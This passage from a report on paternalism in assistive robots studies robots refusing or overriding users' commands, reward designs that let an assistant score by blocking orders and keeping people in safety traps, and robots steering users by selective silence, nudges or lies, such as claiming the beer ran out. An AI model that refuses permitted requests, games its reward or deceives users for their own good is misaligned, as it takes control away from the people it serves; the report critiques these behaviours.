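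The wheelchair would have to determine what Beth agreed to, whether she understood it, and whether the order it is refusing is the kind she had in mind, because she might want to enter the shop to help a friend who has fallen. The hardest thing to determine is whether she has changed her mind. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who expects to inherit land. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he does ask. Ulysses' longing ends once the ship has passed the Sirens, but the nobleman's new opinion may be as considered as his old one, so it isn't obvious that his earlier wish should prevail.

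Mill held that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give it up altogether. An instruction that a robot would never let its user cancel raises the same objection on a smaller scale.

One solution is to let the user cancel at any time but make the cancellation take effect later. In the earlier example of a doughnut worth 5 and a later meal worth 8, the person preferred the meal from five steps away but the doughnut once she was in the shop. If a cancellation takes five steps to take effect, cancelling now can't get her today's doughnut. It affects only choices at least five steps away, and for those she still prefers the meal, so she has no reason to cancel. But if her tastes have changed and a doughnut is now worth 9 to her, she prefers it at any distance and will cancel.

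The right delay depends on how close the two options are in value. With a doughnut worth 7, the person would give in to temptation unless the delay exceeded 20 steps. A long delay is also hard on someone who has truly changed her mind, because she has to live under the old rule until it ends. This might be tolerable if the robot controls access to doughnuts, but not if it controls access to someone's painkillers.

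### Why disabled users face more of it

In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) ask whom robots are likely to treat paternalistically. Ableism is prejudice and discrimination against disabled people. *Ableist paternalism* rests on the assumption that people need help or supervision simply because they are disabled. It includes giving unwanted help, treating adults as children, and dismissing their decisions because they supposedly don't know what they want. In *robot-mediated paternalism*, a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who doesn't know its aim or doesn't want it. Ghosh and her co-authors call this "mediated" because the intentions belong to the robot's designers.

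Their definition covers more than refusals. A robot that nudges its user towards healthy recipes could meet it, and so could one that physically removes unhealthy food, an example from Ghosh and colleagues' poster. They also mention robotic wheelchairs, which can easily override people who depend on them to move around.

Ghosh and colleagues' main case is María, an older woman who has trouble with her memory, vision and balance after a stroke. She lives alone and has turned down both a visiting nurse and assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and alert him, but she doesn't want it. Ghosh and colleagues argue that imposing the robot on her would be paternalistic, and so would each alert it sent without her consent. If she accepted the robot and later told it to stop reporting to Matthew, its designers would have to decide whose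 instructions it should follow. Ghosh and colleagues want mother and son to decide together about the robot and what it does, but they leave open what should happen if the two can't agree.

Disabled people face more paternalism partly because others have long made decisions for them. Designers who see disability as a defect for technology to fix are more likely to build a robot that supervises its user. Clinicians, relatives and funders often have more influence over the design than the user does. *HRI Accessibility Lecture and Activity* therefore advises researchers to support disabled users' goals, not just those of clinicians and caregivers.

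This critique creates a difficulty even for soft paternalism, which requires the robot to judge whether a choice is uninformed or involuntary. Ableist assumptions distort exactly these judgements. A robot can mistake slow speech or unsteady joystick control for confusion. If it questions orders on the basis of such signs, it would question disabled users more often than others, even if everyone's choices were equally sound. Disabled users are also less able to get around a refusal, so an error harms them more.

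Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care sometimes overrides a person's decision, for instance when someone with dementia is in danger, provided that it promotes the person's autonomy as far as possible. They therefore do not conclude that a robot should always obey. Rechenmacher (2025), writing about palliative care, similarly distinguishes care from paternalism by how far each takes the patient's will into account. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, warn that technology designed for complete independence can strip disabled users of control, while uncritically embracing mutual dependence can bring paternalism back.

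Ghosh and colleagues propose looking for ableist paternalism at three levels: inequalities of power among the people involved, the process of designing the robot, and the robot's interactions with its user. They plan to turn this into a checklist of questions for designers because they think situations vary too much for universal rules. Designers could use the checklist to uncover the reasons behind a refusal before a robot enters anyone's home, but it would not settle what the robot should do when María gives an order.

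### Tests for refusing a command

In *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed five tests for whether a robot should accept a command, which Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues summarize in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026). The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, and whether it can do it now, given its other goals. It then checks whether its social role obliges it to do the task and whether doing so would violate any norm. It accepts the command only if the command passes all five tests. In a well-known demonstration, Briggs and Scheutz's small robot refused to walk off the edge of a table until a person promised to catch it.

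If the woman asks for the left bottle, the arm has a procedure for reaching it, can carry it out, has no competing task, and has the role of helping her. It can therefore refuse for her own good only on the last test, which depends on the norms the designer specified. If those norms forbid letting people risk harm, the robot is a hard paternalist; if they forbid it only when people don't know the risk, it is a soft one.

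*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) considers the plan behind a command as well as the command itself. Guide dogs learn to refuse unsafe orders, which is called *intelligent disobedience*. In a model that Reuth Mirsky developed with Peter Stone, the robot has a standing objective, such as keeping its user safe, and interprets the user's immediate goal. It infers how the user plans to reach that goal and checks whether the plan conflicts with the goal or the standing objective. If so, it mediates by suggesting another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command. For example, a guide robot might recognize that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing that its handler can't safely use, and immediately suggest another route.

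Objecting early leaves more time to talk, but it also relies more on the robot's model of the person, because the robot is objecting to something the person has not asked for yet. For example, the robot might object to a crossing when its handler plans to meet a friend before reaching it.

Mirsky also ranks disobedience by the robot's level of autonomy, from 0 to 5. A robot at level 0 follows a fixed program and can only seem to disobey. At level 1 it supports a person's actions, as a grammar checker does. At level 2 it handles some subtasks alone and can ignore an instruction, which this report calls refusing, like a guide dog that won't step into the road. At level 3 it can take over for a while, which this report calls overriding, like a guide dog that pulls its handler around an obstacle. At level 4 it acts continuously within limits that people set, and disobedience means breaking those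 limits, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At level 5 nobody gives it instructions, so it could disobey only by rejecting its whole mission.

This scale ranks the robot's autonomy, which is a poor guide to how much autonomy a refusal takes from the person. Mirsky describes level 1 as leaving corrections to the user, but gives the example of a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion, which overrides an explicit decision. A wheelchair that blends its own steering with its driver's counts as disobedient at level 2, even though it may only be removing a wobble the driver never intended.

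Mirsky recommends starting with robots that fully share their users' goals and have clear limits on their freedom to disobey, and keeping ultimate control with the robots' human designers. This guards against a robot that pursues its own goals, but it doesn't protect users from designers who are wrong about what is good for them, the problem Ghosh and colleagues describe.

### Rewarding an assistant for each harm it prevents

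The Intelligent Disobedience Game shows what can go wrong when a designer turns the guide dog's job into a reward. In the version that Hornig and Mirsky prepared for training software, the assistant receives these rewards:

| | The order is harmful | The order is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant blocks it | 1 | −1 |
| Assistant obeys it | −1 | 0 |

The person gets 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for coming to harm and 0 otherwise. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the game lasts one step and some action leads to the goal, the person asks for that action and the assistant obeys, so the person earns 1 and the assistant 0. If no action leads to the goal, the assistant blocks anything harmful, so the person earns 0 whatever they ask for, and the assistant earns 1 if the request is harmful.

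The assistant gains nothing when a journey goes well, so it can score higher when the person is in a safety trap, where no safe action leads to the goal or out of the trap. Suppose half of a trapped person's orders are harmful. Over 100 orders, the assistant earns about 50 points by blocking the harmful ones, compared with 0 for taking the person where they wanted to go. The assistant can even gain by blocking good orders. If the person gives up on the direct route after two refusals and enters a trap, the assistant has lost 2 points and can expect to recover them within four more orders.

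In the game, insisting on the direct route protects a person only because they know for certain which orders lead to the goal, and because those orders are never harmful. A blind handler whose guide dog refuses to cross has no such certainty and would be foolish to insist.

A designer could instead give the assistant a reward of 0 for blocking a harmful order. Blocking would still score better than obeying, which loses a point, but the assistant would gain no more from a trap than from a successful journey. To make the assistant prefer the journey, the designer would have to reward it for arriving. It would then need to know the person's goal, which Hornig and Mirsky's assistant does not know.

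Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the assistant always recognizes harm. An assistant that can't must decide how likely harm has to be before it refuses. If the probability of harm is p, blocking a single order earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and obeying it earns −p, so the assistant should block when p is above one third. Suppose that 1 per cent of orders are harmful, and that an alarm goes off for 99 per cent of those and for 5 per cent of harmless ones. The chance of harm after an alarm is then one in six, which is below one third, so an assistant with these rewards would ignore the alarm and obey, even if the order was to lead its handler into the road.

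The rewards are flawed because they penalize getting hit by a car no more than an unnecessary wait. If obeying a harmful order loses H points instead of 1, the threshold for refusing falls to 1/(H + 2). With H at 98, the assistant blocks any order with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm. It would then refuse after every alarm, and five out of six refusals would stop a harmless order. The right value of H depends on how serious the harm is and on how much the person minds danger and delay. A designer who chooses one value for everyone decides how much risk each user may take.

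Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that mistakes also make the traps more dangerous. An assistant that misses 1 per cent of harmful orders, independently each time, has a 63 per cent chance of obeying at least one of a hundred such orders. A person kept in a trap goes on giving harmful orders, so keeping them there is not even safe.

### Refusals a person may overrule

Slavkovik and colleagues accept that robots should sometimes refuse, but they also think that people should often be able to overrule the refusal. The robot must give its reasons, and the person can then contest them. Whether the person wins depends on the kind of reason:

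| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | A robot with an empty battery can't fetch a sandwich | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | A robot objects to a risk the user accepts | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings | An industrial robot would endanger nearby workers | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | Driving off-road would damage a robot taxi | In an emergency |
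| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| It is inefficient | Another robot will clean up the spill later | In an emergency |

To overrule a refusal based on safety or efficiency, users only have to show that they have the authority and accept liability. If the refusal is based on a norm, they have to argue their case with the robot. The transfer of liability matters because some refusals that look paternalistic may be meant to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits, and a user who takes on the liability removes that motive.

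The principle behind the second and third rows is close to Mill's. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that bystanders can't consent to a risk in the way an operator can, so the operator shouldn't be able to impose it on them. But they apply this principle inconsistently. They give an order to send phishing emails as an example of an unethical command, and under their table a user could overrule the robot's refusal, although the victims haven't consented either. Their example of a user who accepts a danger is a surgeon who wants to take a risky approach, but the danger is to the patient.

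A more serious inconsistency concerns an example in which a blind person tells a robot guide dog to go when the pedestrian light is green, but a driver is running the red light. Slavkovik and colleagues group this with cases where obeying would directly cause serious harm to the user or someone else, and they say the person should have no power to command the machine. Yet they later argue, and indicate in their table, that people should be able to overrule refusals that protect only themselves.

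One way to reconcile the two is to apply Mill's bridge example. The blind person doesn't know about the car and there may be no time to explain, so the robot can stay still without defying a decision the person has really made. Almost anyone would withdraw the order once told that a car is coming. If the person still insisted on walking in front of the car, Feinberg's sliding scale would justify refusing for longer, because the harm would be irreversible and the order is a strong sign that something is wrong. But if the danger is only the ordinary risk of a quiet road, the person can overrule the refusal as soon as the robot has explained it. This reading gives the user more say than Slavkovik and colleagues' rule for the guide dog, and it depends on the robot explaining itself quickly, which a real dog can't do.

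Whether a robot may refuse a person for their own good also depends on whether people use their power to overrule it. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in health care settings followed a physical robot's instructions more than a tablet's and trusted the robot more, although researchers found no difference in trust in some other settings. Someone used to following a robot's instructions may treat its first objection as final.

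Since it would be tedious for a robot to examine every command, Slavkovik and colleagues suggest three ways to decide which ones to examine. The robot could have a fixed list, or start checking when it reaches some threshold, such as a low battery. It could also learn which situations, tasks and users call for a check. This last option needs particular care because, if relatives and engineers have mostly questioned the orders of disabled users, a robot that learns from their records will do the same.

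### The alcoholic who asks for a beer

Slavkovik and colleagues' examples include a robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. They credit this example to *Roboethics as a Design Challenge* (2022), which describes a competition to program a simulated robot that delivers things around a home. But that paper's abstract instead gives the example of an underage family member asking for an alcoholic drink. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes the household, which includes a single mother, her teenage daughter and the daughter's college-aged boyfriend. The only full entry treated the robot as an extension of the mother. The robot would not deliver alcohol when she was out, or bring the boyfriend a drink unless she asked for it.

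The example of the alcoholic probably comes from an earlier poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, which also wrote the account of the competition. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results. In the poll, Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic whose age and poor health prevent her from fetching things or cooking, so a care robot does these tasks for her. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink. Emma is a competent adult, which matters because hardly anyone objects to paternalism towards children, and Mill explicitly exempted them from his principle.

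On Mill's view, the robot may remind Emma of the doctor's advice but should then bring her the drink. He opposed the prohibition of alcohol and thought drunkenness justified interference only when it endangered others or led someone to neglect a duty to them. If Emma is already too drunk to think clearly, his exception for people who can't reflect would let the robot wait.

For Feinberg, the answer depends on whether she is choosing voluntarily. She knows the risk because her doctor told her. Her craving may reduce her control, but the robot can't tell from the word "alcoholic" by how much, or whether she could have declined this drink. It could ask her and check whether she is drunk. If she is sober and informed, it would still have little basis for concluding that her choice is involuntary.

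Conly's argument seems to fit this case well, but it depends on whether Emma wants to stop drinking. Her doctor wants her to stop, but nobody in the story says that she does. If she would rather enjoy her remaining years with a drink in the evening, a refusal doesn't serve her long-term goals. If she does want to stop, a refusal might still fail, because she could ask a neighbour for a drink. Refusing every drink on health grounds could also harm her, because heavy drinkers who stop suddenly can suffer seizures and even die without medical treatment.

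The disability critique points out that Emma faces a refusal only because she needs help fetching things, which the other views tend to miss. A drinker with the same diagnosis who could walk would get the drink from the kitchen, and nobody would propose a machine to stop them. In the poll's other, similar case, Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke and asks his robot for junk food against his doctor's advice. If it would be wrong to lock a healthy adult's fridge for the same reason, it is hard to see how Emma's or Jack's impairment could make a refusal right.

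In more than three quarters of the 325 responses, people favoured bringing what the patient asked for at least sometimes if the patient owned the robot. Fewer than half did if someone else owned it. Yet people split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. None of the ethical views gives it much weight, since who owns the robot doesn't change how a drink affects Emma. People may have taken ownership as a clue to the robot's job. In Briggs and Scheutz's terms, a robot that Emma bought has the role of her assistant, while one that a hospital sent has a role more like a nurse's, and people may expect a nurse to follow the doctor's advice.

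Hornig and Mirsky's rewards would suit Emma's case poorly. If a designer classed alcohol as harmful, the robot would earn a point each time it refused her a drink. It would score highest if she kept asking, and it would gain nothing from helping her to stop wanting one. Mirsky notes that areas such as mental health have complex goals and slow feedback, which encourages designers to make robots err on the side of compliance. Helping Emma with her drinking also involves complex goals and slow feedback.

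Slavkovik and colleagues would let the robot refuse to bring Emma a beer and let her overrule it, but how she overrules it depends on how the robot classifies its objection. If it refuses because alcohol is unsafe for her, she only has to accept the risk. But they class the beer case as normative, so she would have to argue with the robot. She should not have to win that argument to get a beer, because she relies on the robot for every drink, including water.

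One poll respondent suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. Another suggested that the patient and doctor program it together. The second idea is better because it allows Emma to consent in advance. If she wants to drink less, she could get medical advice on how fast to cut down, then agree to a daily limit and a rule that any change to it takes effect the next morning. The robot could then refuse her a third beer tonight because she had authorized it to. If she cancelled the limit and still wanted it gone the next morning, when she was sober, the robot would have to bring her the beer.

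## Can a robot advise or steer without taking over the choice?

Emma's robot could bring her every beer she orders and still try to change what she orders. It could tell her how many she has had, save that reminder for moments when she is likely to listen, move towards the kettle when she seems undecided, keep the beer at the back of the fridge, or falsely claim that she has run out. None of these would look to her like a refusal, but the harder the robot's influence is to notice and resist, the less control she has over the choice. When the robot reminds her how many she has had, she can explain why she wants another anyway. She has no chance to do that if she believes the beer has run out.

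### Advice a person can turn down

De Peuter and Kaski's assistant, which infers a person's rewards and biases from their reactions to advice, can only ask whether they have considered a particular action. The person then does whatever they like. If the suggestion looks better than their own idea by an amount g, they switch to it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−g/β)).

Here g measures how the options look to the person, biases included. But the assistant scores the outcome by how well it actually serves the person's goals, as far as it can infer them, so it has to account for the difference when it plans.

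One test problem is managing stock. Suppose a pessimistic baker plans to bake 6 croissants. Baking 12 would be worth 5 more to her, but it looks 2 worse than her own plan because she expects few customers. With β at 1, she would accept that suggestion 12 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of 0.6. Baking 8 would be worth only 2 more, but if it looks as good to her as her own plan, she would accept it half the time, for an expected gain of 1. The assistant therefore suggests 8, even though it calculates that baking 12 would be better.

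She remains free to say no, but she may take the suggestion for the assistant's honest opinion. The assistant could instead show her the demand forecast. If that corrected her pessimism, she would see how good 12 is, and the assistant would no longer have a reason to hold back. De Peuter and Kaski mention that advice could include such supporting information, but they tested only suggestions without it.

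The assistant also has to learn the rewards and biases of the person it is advising. Before each suggestion, it runs many simulations, each with a different guess at those rewards and biases. If all the simulated people react to a suggestion in the same way, the real person's reaction will reveal little about which guess is right, so the assistant sometimes benefits from making a suggestion to which they react differently.

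In the other test problem, simulated people planned a day trip from 100 sights, and about half of them would not consider adding a sight more than 500 metres from their current route. From the 18th interaction on, people who received advice had better trips than people whose assistants learned their rewards and then took over. A hybrid assistant that could also change the trip itself needed only eight interactions, partly because it could add distant sights that people would have rejected. In this report's terms, the hybrid assistant overrode them, and De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they could not interrupt it.

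Advice alone did best over a full run of the stock problem. The average score was 123.7 for people without help, 165.6 when an assistant learned their rewards and took over, 175.0 with the hybrid and 185.5 with advice alone. Even an automatic system that knew people's true rewards scored only 187.6. So leaving the decision with the person lowered the score very little here, and giving the assistant direct control lowered it more.

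De Peuter and Kaski think advice does well largely because people ignore bad suggestions, whereas a bad action takes effect at once. But the simulated people responded to advice as the assistant's model assumed, and real people who defer to machines would lose this protection. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with a very accurate model of someone could exploit that person's biases to weaken their control.

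### Choosing when to speak

People soon stop listening to an assistant that objects to everything. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) give the example of a driver whose car warns of a collision every time they pull into their own garage. The driver learns to ignore the warnings and may then miss one that matters.

In their model, a person makes a series of decisions. Without advice, the person is always right in familiar situations and right 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, and the person's *engagement* is the probability that they follow it. Each piece of advice they didn't need cuts their engagement by 30 per cent. When they make a mistake, or when advice saves them from one, engagement rises by 30 per cent of the distance to 1. If the assistant says nothing and the person is right, engagement stays the same.

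Suppose a robot arm gives its user five needless warnings about a cup she picks up every day. Her engagement, the chance that she follows a warning, starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.7 each time, so it falls to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The arm then warns her as she reaches for an unfamiliar bottle. If she ignores the warning, her chance of getting it right is 0.3, so her overall chance is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3, or about 42 per cent. If the arm had kept quiet about the cup, she would have followed the warning about the bottle and been certain to get it right.

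The assistant can't observe engagement, so it estimates it from the person's decisions and looks several steps ahead before advising. In a demonstration of 100 decisions, the person got 91 per cent right with this assistant, 85 per cent with one that always gave advice and 77 per cent with none. In the main comparison, the advantage over constant advice was only three points, 86.6 per cent against 83.6. Withholding advice helped only when the person rarely needed it. The advantage vanished when the person was right only 80 per cent of the time in familiar situations, because the best policy was then to advise every time.

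Steyvers and Mayer did not have to choose a penalty for nagging, because nagging makes a person less attentive later. But this also means that a person's wish to be left alone has no weight in itself, so an assistant would incur no penalty for interrupting someone who patiently listened to every warning.

An assistant can also steer people by staying silent. In the model, a person who makes a mistake without advice becomes more likely to heed the assistant afterwards, so an assistant could gain attention by letting someone fail. The simulated assistant seems to have kept quiet mainly in familiar situations, but nothing in its reward rules out letting people fail for this purpose. The model also treats every ignored warning as either irrelevant or a lost opportunity, though people sometimes ignore a warning because they know something the robot does not. Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested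 the model on people.

### Guiding through movement

A robot can also convey its assessment of a situation by the way it moves. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021) tested this in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, using a chase through a maze on a computer screen. A participant and a software agent each moved one piece and had to trap one of two fleeing objects between them without turning back. The nearer object was sometimes the wrong one to chase because it could escape down a side path. The agent could calculate this, but people found it hard to judge.

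Each participant worked with three agents. The *supportive* agent assumed that the participant's target was fixed and tried to help catch it. The *explicit guidance* agent worked out the best target and displayed it on the screen. The *implicit guidance* agent relied on the participant to infer its target from its movements alone, much as a robot arm infers its user's goal from the joystick. The shortest path from its starting point led towards both objects and so revealed little, while a detour made its target obvious. Each step took one point off the score and a successful capture added 100, so a short detour lowered the score only slightly.

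Nakahashi and Yamada recruited 100 adults in Japan online and excluded three who failed simple checks. Participants caught the best object significantly more often with either kind of guidance than with the supportive agent, and the difference between explicit and implicit guidance was not significant. When asked whether they felt they had the initiative, participants gave the implicit agent higher ratings than the explicit one, which the researchers interpret as greater perceived autonomy.

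This question measures something close to the sense of agency, but answers to another question suggest that this feeling may not have matched people's actual autonomy. Ratings of how easy it was to find the agent's target did not differ significantly between the three agents, even though the implicit agent took detours to reveal its target. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people may not have recognized the guidance as a sign of the agent's intention. If so, some may have felt in charge partly because they hadn't noticed the influence. However, the ratings were not significantly higher for the agent that openly displayed the target, so people may have misunderstood the question.

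The explicit agent is also a poor proxy for open advice. It gave no reasons, and it treated it as certain from the start that the participant would go for the best object, so nothing they did could change its plan. Nobody could catch anything alone, so having a partner that would not adapt to them may have made people feel they lacked initiative. The display also contained more information, which Nakahashi and Yamada think may explain why people found this agent harder to work with.

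The participants also had no reason of their own to prefer one object, unlike a woman who wants to read the label on the left-hand bottle. If her robot arm drifts briefly towards the right-hand bottle, she may take the movement as a suggestion, much like a light on the safer bottle. If the arm keeps drifting after she corrects it, it is no longer informing her, and she has to work against it to reach the bottle she wants.

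### Arranging the options

The robot can influence her before she touches the joystick by placing the safer bottle closer to her. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended this kind of influence. They define a *nudge* as a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose, without removing any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. They argue that somebody has to arrange the food in a cafeteria and no arrangement is neutral, so the designer might as well choose one that leaves people better off by their own standards, provided that anyone who disagrees can easily choose something else. They call this *libertarian paternalism*.

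A robot that lays a table has to put the bottles somewhere, but it can put them where the person asked or where she left them, rather than choosing positions to influence her. It also has many more ways to influence her than a cafeteria owner, who sets out one counter for everyone. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Wanted* points out that autonomous systems may choose whom to nudge, tailor the method to each person and learn from what works. A robot with a model of her biases could keep rearranging the table until she stopped choosing the left-hand bottle.

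Critics object that nudges bypass people's reasoning. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that when a nudge works by exploiting flaws in how people decide, it reduces their control over their own evaluation, even if every option remains. Rational persuasion does not do this, since it gives people something to assess. The objection applies less to a reminder that a bottle is heavy, which prompts the woman to think, than to placing the bottle where she will take it only because she tends to reach for the nearest thing without thinking. Defenders can reply that her habit would have operated anyway, on whatever happened to be nearest. This reply is good when the alternative is chance, but weaker when she could have arranged the table herself.

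Robot nudges can also serve other people's interests. In a 2016 paper, the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin asked whether companion robots should nudge their users towards being more just, drawing on John Rawls's principles of justice. They discuss designs in which users must opt in to the nudges, can opt out of them, or cannot avoid them. *Nudging Robot Engineers* (2021) gives two more examples: a system that detects gendered nouns and tries to nudge users towards less stereotyped language, and robots that try to enforce mask-wearing and social distancing during the pandemic. Thaler and Sunstein's defence does not cover such cases if the user doesn't share the aim. Mill's harm principle could support some pressure to wear a mask, because masks protect bystanders, but it would give little support to a robot that corrects its owner's gendered language at home.

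One reply to these worries is that nudges should be transparent. Thaler and Sunstein say that designers should use only nudges they would be willing to defend publicly. The philosopher Luc Bovens distinguishes announcing a general policy of nudging from letting an attentive person recognize each nudge as it happens. A sentence in the robot's manual would only announce the policy. If the robot told the woman that it had put the lighter bottle nearer because the other one often slips, she could recognize the nudge and ask the robot to switch the bottles.

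Knowing about a nudge may not be enough to resist it. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people a hypothetical form about end-of-life care with one option already selected. The preselection still had much of its effect on people's choices when the researchers told them about it beforehand. This suggests that a designer can disclose a nudge without making it useless, but that disclosure does not fully restore people's control over the choice.

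Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, raise the same concern about social robots, whose faces and gestures trigger social responses that people may be unable to suppress. In studies they cite, one robot got people to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer by using a script suited to their culture, and others led people to pour orange juice on a plant or take a wrong turn in an evacuation. These studies show that robots can influence people strongly, but not that a clear warning would have failed to help. Berzuk and colleagues infer that mainly from how deep-rooted the responses seem to be.

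A robot can also nudge people by being engaging. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, a guide to values in human-robot interaction, describes research in which people followed a robot's suggestions more when it was engaging than when it acted as a moderating influence. Its sources include work on a companion robot for people who drink alone. A designer who wanted Emma to drink less might therefore make her robot more engaging, but this would influence her without giving her any new reason to drink less.

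How easily someone can refuse a nudge depends on the person, so the other common reply, that nudges are easy to refuse, may not hold for everyone. Moving a bottle 30 centimetres further away hardly matters to someone who can reach across the table, but it might add a minute of joystick work for a person with weak hands. An arrangement that only nudges the first person can obstruct the second, so a designer should measure the time and effort that refusing takes for the person using the robot.

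### False and selective information

The most hidden method changes what the person believes. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online to imagine a two-member team searching a building for earthquake victims. One group of 49 judged how they themselves should treat a human teammate, a second group of 50 judged a robot's treatment of a human, and a third group of 48 judged how they should treat a robot. They rated these tactics on a five-point scale:

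| Tactic | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | One teammate falsely reports that an area is already clear | The other searches elsewhere |
| White lie | One claims that a door is blocked instead of listing all the rubble | A single false fact explains an odd route |
| Blocking a path | One obstructs the other's route | The other has to unlock a door that the first also needs |

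People were sharply divided over belief shaping, and their answers hardly depended on who was deceiving whom. White lies were more popular, especially when told to a robot, which about 60 per cent approved of. Approval of white lies largely disappeared when people were told that the teammate would probably find out, unless the teammate was a robot. Opinions on blocking a human teammate's path were mixed when a person did it and somewhat more favourable when a robot did it. About 60 per cent approved of blocking a robot's path. Across all the questions, people judged deception of a human almost identically whether the deceiver was a person or a robot, and approval was about 10 points higher when a robot was deceived.

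The survey also included a subtler case, in which the explanation is true but played no part in the decision. One teammate explains their route by saying that two parts of the building do not connect on the upper part of the map, although they did not consider this when planning it. Only 15 per cent objected when both teammates were human, and support was higher still when a robot gave the explanation. But such an explanation can leave a person unable to respond to the real reason. If a robot arm objects to the left-hand bottle because its manufacturer fears a lawsuit, but mentions only the poor grip, the woman may improve the grip and find that the robot still objects.

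These answers are weak evidence about how people would react to a robot that deceived them. Participants judged what they would do to a teammate or watched a robot do it to someone else, but none took the part of the person misled. They also knew from the questions that the tactic worked, whereas a real robot would have to predict whether it would. If the robot falsely reported an area as clear and then broke down before searching it, nobody might look for victims there. In the printed question about blocking a path, participants judged whether it is fine "to provide this untrue information", but nobody provides any in that scenario, so it is unclear what they were approving.

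A hypothetical case also can't show how trust changes over months. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare their scenarios with placebos, which depend on patients' trust in their doctors and so become less effective as the deception becomes widely known. A person who catches a home robot in one useful lie has reason to doubt its later warnings, even true ones. The lies in the survey were meant to help the team and the victims, so the survey doesn't show whether people would accept being lied to for their own good, as Emma would be if her robot claimed that the beer had run out.

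### What standards and law require

In June 2017, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved work on a standard for robots and other systems that nudge people, or influence their behaviour by subtle means. The *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (P7008) would have organizations follow set processes for designing, monitoring and evaluating these systems, and produce evidence that they had taken adequate steps to prevent harm. It was still a draft in 2026 and was not among the new standards IEEE approved in June, July and September of that year.

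An IEEE description of the project defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" meant to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than Thaler and Sunstein's definition, because it covers both an open recommendation and a lie. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society says the finished standard should rest on respect for informed, non-coerced choice. It should also require designers to assess the risks of nudging and check its effects after people start using the system. Such checks would matter most for robots that learn, because their designers can't list every nudge in advance.

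The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that the prohibitions cover any AI system, which would include the software that runs a home robot. Companies that break the prohibitions face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

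According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, the ban applies only if a system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique that materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to decide, and that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. An arm that drifts towards the safer bottle would almost certainly be legal under both bans, even if its user never noticed.

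Emma's case could be different. If her robot lied that the beer had run out, and she had a seizure after suddenly stopping drinking, the robot would have deceived her, changed her behaviour and contributed to serious harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply without any intention to manipulate, so the designers' good intentions might not protect them. *Recital 29* of the Act says that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment or physical rehabilitation that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. That would protect a treatment programme that Emma had agreed to, but agreeing to cut down would not mean she had consented to being lied to.

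If María's son privately used a robot to mislead her at home, the Act's obligations for users of AI systems would not apply to him. The manufacturer would still have to comply with the Act, and the European Commission expects it to build in safeguards against misuse it can reasonably foresee.

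## How can a robot's objective give weight to a person's own choice?

Laws against manipulation cover only the most harmful kinds of influence. In ordinary cases, how much a person's choice counts depends on the robot's *objective*, meaning the reward it tries to maximize and any limits on how it may do so. If the reward covers only the task, her choice counts only as evidence of what would be good for her, which is why the robot in the coffee and tea example overrode an order for an expected gain of just 0.19. Researchers have tried three ways to make the choice count for more: penalizing the robot for going against the person, limiting how far it may depart from her command, and letting her overrule anything it proposes.

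### A penalty for disagreement

In a table-clearing task, Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the robot 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the other. To stop it from ignoring the joystick, they deducted 0.32 points for every step in which the robot and the user pursued different bottles.

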